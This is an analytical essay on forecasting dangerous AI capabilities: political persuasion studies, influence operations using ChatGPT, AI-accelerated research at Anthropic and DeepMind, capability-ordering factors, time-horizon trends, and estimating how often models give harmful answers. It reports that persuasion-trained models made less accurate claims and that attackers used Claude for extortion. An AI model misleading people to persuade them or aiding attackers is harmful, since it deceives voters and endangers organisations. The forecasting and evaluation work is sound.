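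Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how well models could change political opinions. In one of them, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations changed opinions more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to the person helped less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

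Targeted training improves persuasion more than model size does, so developers could produce a persuasive model suddenly by using such training, or delay one by avoiding it. If persuasion improved mainly with model size, it would rise roughly in step with other abilities.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about ten points.

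Neither study compared models with the best human persuaders. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with people who earned a bonus for persuading somebody to choose a particular answer in a quiz. The model persuaded more often, but the people were ordinary online participants. Altman's order looks right if "superhuman" means better than such people, because models in late 2026 still fall short of Epoch AI's own staff at research. But if it means better than a skilled politician or salesperson, nobody has shown that either milestone has been reached.

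The survey's 40% forecast can't answer the question either. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would handle the risk through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Other developers still assess persuasion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons such as bioweapons.

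### Why persuasive models have had little reach

People in these experiments agreed to talk to a model and were usually paid, but a propagandist has to get people's attention first. Suppose a conversation changes one mind in ten and an advertisement changes one in a thousand. If a thousand people have the conversation and a million see the advertisement, the conversation changes 100 minds and the advertisement changes 1,000.

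The campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had this difficulty. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Russian operation that set up a front research centre in Latin America, apparently with unwitting local staff, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread so widely that officials denied them. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention.

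Both operations got most of their reach from older methods, namely a front organisation and news outlets willing to publish. ChatGPT made the material cheaper to produce, but not necessarily more convincing. However, OpenAI could report only the operations it detected, and a successful one might be harder to notice. Reach also doesn't show whether opinions changed, and nobody appears to have measured that for either operation.

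### The AI Futures Project grades itself

Autonomy forecasts increasingly concern whether AI can do AI research, since a system with that ability would speed up progress on every other capability. RE-Bench was meant to track this ability, and by the end of 2025 the best model had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI warned against drawing strong conclusions from that result. The benchmark has seven well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

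"AI 2027" described how such research might become automated. It gave 2027 as the most likely year for very advanced AI, although its median forecasts were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Progress varied across the scenario's predictions, whereas a uniform 65% of the predicted pace would have been an error only in timing. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, and AI's contribution to research speed was also behind schedule. So the scenario put some milestones in the wrong order as well as too early, because revenue arrived before technical advances that were predicted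 to come first. It correctly predicted that AI would help with programming before it helped much with the rest of AI research.

AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027" did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

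Less than three months later, they made a large one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

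### The evidence from Anthropic

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

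2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They estimate that AI's contribution to research went from behind the "AI 2027" schedule in early 2026 to five months ahead of it.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli calculates, the same formula puts the speed-up from AI below 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

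Anthropic has tied a warning threshold to the acceleration of AI research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the company's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said it might soon meet this definition, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

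### Google DeepMind's account

In October, by contrast, Google's Argon report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and investment.

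On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The lab had released three more models since Argon, so its situation may have changed. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

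Google and Anthropic could both be right about their own research, because they may use AI differently. AI can also do much of the programming without speeding up the whole process if experiments still wait for chips or for people to choose what to try. Neither account shows that AI can replace researchers. Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval to find out whether it can, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer is no. The AI Futures Project's forecast therefore relies on the acceleration continuing until AI can do the parts of research it still does badly.

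### Three different orders

The order in which these capabilities arrive depends on whether a forecaster defines arrival as success on tests, serious use, or harm. The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, with 1 for the capability furthest ahead.

| | Tests against people | Extent of use | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hacking | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI research | 3 | 1 | 3 |

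In tests, models do best at persuasion, where they have beaten paid human persuaders and outperformed political advertisements. Hacking comes next, since models solve most competition tasks but have a weaker record when working alone. Models beat experts on RE-Bench's short research tasks but fail at broader research.

Ranked by use, AI research comes first because developers, who have no need to hide their work, already rely on AI for much of their programming. Attackers have used models for hacking and propaganda, but models did more of the work in the known hacking cases than in the propaganda.

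Hacking has done the clearest harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The known propaganda campaigns had limited effects, and nobody has traced a large harm to faster AI research. Such harm could be much larger than the others and leave less time to respond, so its place at the bottom of the last column is a poor guide to how urgent it is to prepare.

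## Can these factors predict when dangerous capabilities appear?

Data supply, automatic checking and commercial value help explain why AI proved new theorems before it could fold laundry as fast as a shop worker. If they also apply to dangerous capabilities, a forecaster in 2022 could have used them to decide which danger to prepare for first. The table below scores six capabilities from 0 to 2 on each of these factors and on whether they require manual work. A higher score means the capability should arrive earlier. The commercial value score is for the most similar harmless skill, because that is the skill developers have a commercial reason to train.

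| Capability | Data | Checking | Commercial value | No hands needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Mass persuasion | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Virology knowledge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Automated AI research | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Running whole cyber attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hands-on laboratory help | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In 2022 there was plenty of public code, a program could confirm a software flaw by triggering it, and programmers were already using AI assistants. There were centuries of speeches and advertisements to learn persuasion from, but changed opinions are harder to count than clicks. Virology exam questions are easy to mark, but checking advice about an experiment requires running it. AI researchers publish papers and code but few of their failures. Attackers rarely leave a full record of what they did, and practising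 a whole attack requires a realistic network. Almost nobody had recorded the hand movements used in laboratory work, and cells take days to grow.

### Scoring the order

The next table dates each capability by the best evidence so far.

| Capability | Milestone | First met |
|---|---|---|
| Virology knowledge | Outscore virologists on a written test | 2024 |
| Finding software flaws | Solve most tasks in a set of security competitions | 2025 |
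| Mass persuasion | Persuade better than paid people | 2025 |
| Automated AI research | Replace a company's researchers | Unresolved |
| Running whole cyber attacks | Attack without people making the main decisions | Unresolved |
| Hands-on laboratory help | Clearly raise novices' success at a full sequence of tasks | Unresolved |

Six capabilities make 15 pairs. Three pairs are between unresolved capabilities, and software flaws and persuasion arrived in the same year, so 11 pairs have a known order. The factors tie virology with AI research, which leaves ten pairs to score. The factors order eight of the ten correctly, or 80%. Both errors involve virology, which the factors placed after software flaws and persuasion but which arrived before them.

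That is weak evidence of skill. A random order of the six milestones would do at least as well 12% to 22% of the time, depending on how one breaks the tie. The three milestones that AI has met are all tests or experiments, while the three unresolved ones require success at real or realistic work, so part of the apparent order may reflect that tests are easier than work. The score stays at 80% if one dates AI research by RE-Bench, on which models passed the expert baseline in 2025. It falls to 75% if one treats mass persuasion as unresolved until somebody shows an effect on a whole population.

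For the unresolved capabilities, the factors predict that AI research will come first, then whole cyber attacks, then laboratory help. Only one point separates the first two, and Claude's large share of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign suggests that whole attacks could easily come first. The prediction that laboratory help comes last is firmer. A scorer could reasonably give it one more point because a novice can do the physical work, but it would still be last.

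### The hindsight problem

Anyone choosing the factors now already knows most of the outcomes, so the 80% is not a true back-test. Data supply and checking are in the table because they explain why essays, mathematics and code came early, but few people in 2022 would have chosen them. Jason Wei published his rule about checking only in 2025.

The scores are just as easy to adjust to fit the results. Virology could arguably score 2 for checking, since exams have answer keys, and 2 for commercial value, since drug companies pay well for biological knowledge. It would then tie with software flaws at the top, and the factors would correctly predict all ten scored pairs. Both changes are defensible, but they are much easier to think of after seeing the errors.

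A rival rule based on Frey and Osborne's 2013 bottlenecks does about as well, getting five of six scored pairs right, although the same bottlenecks did badly with writing and mathematics. It would put persuasion late because it needs social intelligence, AI research late because it needs creativity, and laboratory help late because it needs physical manipulation, with the other three capabilities earlier. The table also still scores 80% without its checking column. Six capabilities are too few to show which factors matter.

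A fair test would need several things in place before the results came in:

1. Forecasters publish the factors, their weights and the rules for scoring them.
2. Every milestone has a stated threshold and calls for the same kind of evidence, so that nobody compares a written test with a real attack.
3. Several people score the capabilities separately. For past capabilities, a language model trained only on text from before 2022 could do it without knowing the outcomes.
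4. Rival rules, including simple ones, rank the same list.
5. The list is long. If the factors truly order 65% of pairs correctly, the test needs more than 30 independent capabilities for an 80% chance of distinguishing them from guesswork.

Harmless capabilities could supply most of a list that long, since the same factors should apply to them.

Public records are poorly suited to such a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the evidence on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon, and none of the closed models chosen from 2026 had a compute estimate. METR's time-horizon programme also supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements, so an error in its tasks or methods could affect most of the record.

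### Predicting scores from general capability

Statistical methods replace these judgements with trends in past scores, and researchers can test the resulting forecasts on models released later. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) took 77 models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and found the weighted average that captured the most variation between models. This average, which they treat as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more weighted averages, for reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

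They then predicted a model's score on a harder task from its three capability numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three capabilities, and the other letters are constants fitted for each task. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. It worked well even on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. In some cases, they could predict when scores would rise sharply using models that did only slightly better than guessing. They published their formulas in May 2024, and that September the formulas also predicted the scores of 20 newer models well.

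But the formula can predict a model's score on a harder benchmark only once its ordinary benchmark scores are known, so it gives no dates. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added a step that predicts general capability from a model's release date. They tested six methods on 38 existing models. The best method, which used this step and then predicted the benchmark score from general capability, had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Using the date alone gave an error of about 13 points, and the worst method, which started from training compute, was off by about 20. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be.

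Pimpale and colleagues also made real forecasts for January 2026. They used the second-best method, which rates a model's general capability by how often people prefer its answers to another model's, because these ratings were available for nearly all leading models. The table compares their forecasts with the medians from the AI Digest survey and with the results that Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025.

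| Benchmark | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula did about as well as the survey on the first two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench. It also got the order of two milestones wrong. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and the expert level of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026. Models had passed the RE-Bench mark by the end of 2025, when they had reached only 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast's 95% interval for RE-Bench included that date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The RE-Bench score that passed the mark also covered only five of the seven tasks.

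They warned that nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining. This helps explain why their forecast missed, because reinforcement learning was just starting to produce models that reasoned at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a trend from September 2024, which predicted slightly slower progress over the following year than models achieved.

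### Why general capability doesn't give the order

Researchers have repeatedly found signs of a general capability, in that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, and the median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields.

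These figures describe how models rank, but forecasting the order in which capabilities arrive requires ranking tasks. A correlation of 0.73 means that a model near the top on one benchmark will probably be near the top on another. The correlation would be just as high if every model scored well on the first benchmark and close to zero on the second.

Ho and colleagues' formula separates the two questions:

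score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability approaches difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year.

Suppose one dangerous task has a difficulty of 3.0 and another 3.2. If the capability of the best models grows by 0.55 units a year, they reach 50% on the first task about four months before the second. A forecaster who misjudges that growth rate gets both dates wrong but still gets the order right. Overestimating the first task's difficulty at 3.3 would reverse the predicted order, however well the forecaster predicts general capability.

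Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the tasks that matter most for warning. If every model scores close to zero, the scores show that a task is hard but give little indication of how hard. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An overestimate of half a unit would make the predicted date about 11 months too late. A dangerous ability that nobody has tested has no difficulty estimate.

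The choice of pass mark can also change the order. If scores rise gradually on the first task (α = 4) and sharply on the second (α = 10), models still reach 50% on the first task sooner. But they reach 90% on the second task sooner, at a capability of 3.42 compared with 3.55 for the first.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on everything at once. The analysis also found a smaller pattern, typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time, of strength at computer tasks and weakness at vision and mathematics. This is modest evidence for the contingent world, where the order in which capabilities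 appear depends partly on what developers decide to train.

The choice of benchmarks in the average also matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the usual way of calculating general capability picks up quirks of the chosen benchmarks, which could make it worse at predicting scores on new ones. A dangerous capability unlike anything those benchmarks test would be the hardest to predict.

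### Extrapolating time horizons

Time horizons avoid some of these problems because they measure difficulty in human working time, which researchers can estimate before any model succeeds. In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to predict a 24-hour horizon for software tasks at the end of the year, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. Weeks later, a new model reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

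By November the best models had reached a time horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal. If that means 40 hours, the result was above her first median, at the upper edge of her original range, and well below her revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer tasks and the year was not over. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

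Measurement error alone can be as large as a year of progress. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. Switching to a new set of tasks could also look like faster progress. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's test and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

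### Estimating rare behaviour

A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still comply once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated such risks from small samples. For each request, they measured the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer. They then looked at how the riskiest request changed as the number of requests, n, grew, and found that it roughly followed

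log(1/p) = k × n^(−c)

where k and c are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in a million attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

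Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate very small probabilities, which could be used in such forecasts.

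This method is in some ways the most accurate, but it estimates how often an existing model will do something, not when a future model will gain a new ability. It also depends on users continuing to make the same kinds of request, while a determined attacker would adapt. Its main use for early warning is finding abilities that ordinary tests have missed.

### Forecast, adapt or test

Researchers disagree about what to do when forecasts are this uncertain. A government can wait for a capability to appear if it can then build a defence before anyone does serious harm. Otherwise, it has to start building the defence before the capability exists.

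In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extending current trends works for forecasting tasks AI can already do to some extent, but fails for tasks it can't do at all. He points to Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which listed neither programming nor image generation. To forecast tasks AI can't yet do, he would start from the computing and data that a brain needs, and use his version of Moravec's paradox to predict the order in which those capabilities will arrive.

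The best reply to Erdil is that Ruan and colleagues predicted large improvements from models that barely beat chance. With a sensitive enough test, trends may become useful for forecasting earlier than he allows. His own approach is also too imprecise to rank similar dangers. He used it to estimate at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, assuming that finding the right algorithms could take anything up to 10^45 computing operations. That range is far too wide to show whether AI will carry out whole cyber attacks before it automates research. Still, forecasters in 2022 had no trend in AI virology scores to extend, so they would have needed an argument like his.

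In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan favors adapting to new technologies, which he argues spread slowly enough for societies to react once they know what is coming. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, which gave governments plenty of time to plan for displaced drivers, though he thinks they wasted it.

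Narayanan's examples are technologies that many people had to adopt before they had large effects. But one attacker can do serious harm without anyone else adopting the technology. Attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the public fixes came out. A company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for customers either. Narayanan could answer that quick defenders limited the damage from the PHP flaws. But they could act quickly because programmers can write and distribute a software fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best.

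As a middle course, developers can test for dangerous abilities often and act before a model reaches the dangerous level. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a program on past trials with people, then using a new model's benchmark scores to predict how much it would help someone cause harm. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a set threshold. Each danger would have its own predictors, such as biology exams for one and programming tests for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly advises governments to monitor performance on real-world tasks and to write rules that still work if the pace of progress changes.

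Predictions of this kind require data from many trials, and trials are slow. Active Site published the results of its 2025 laboratory trial only after developers had released newer models. o3's virology score would have predicted a larger benefit than the novices showed. A program trained on that one trial could learn to discount such scores just before they started to matter.

A safety margin can allow for slow tests, but it soon becomes very wide. Suppose a model with a time horizon of one working month, or 160 hours, would be dangerous, and a developer tests every three months and needs six months to install protections. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it could grow 5.7-fold in those nine months, so the developer would have to act at 28 hours. The true horizon could also be four times the measured one, which is within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Allowing for that error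 lowers the threshold to about seven hours, which models passed in February 2026.

A developer that acted at seven hours would have spent most of 2026 protecting against a danger that might still be months away, and its competitors would have had good reason to set a narrower margin. But a narrow margin can fail without anyone noticing in time. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for accelerated AI research when the company said it might cross it soon.

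Wide safety margins are easier to justify when the protection is useful anyway. Screening DNA orders and fixing software quickly both help against attackers who never use AI. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected screening and safeguards on models to remove most of the epidemic risk that AI might add. A government could start these measures without knowing which dangerous capability will come next.
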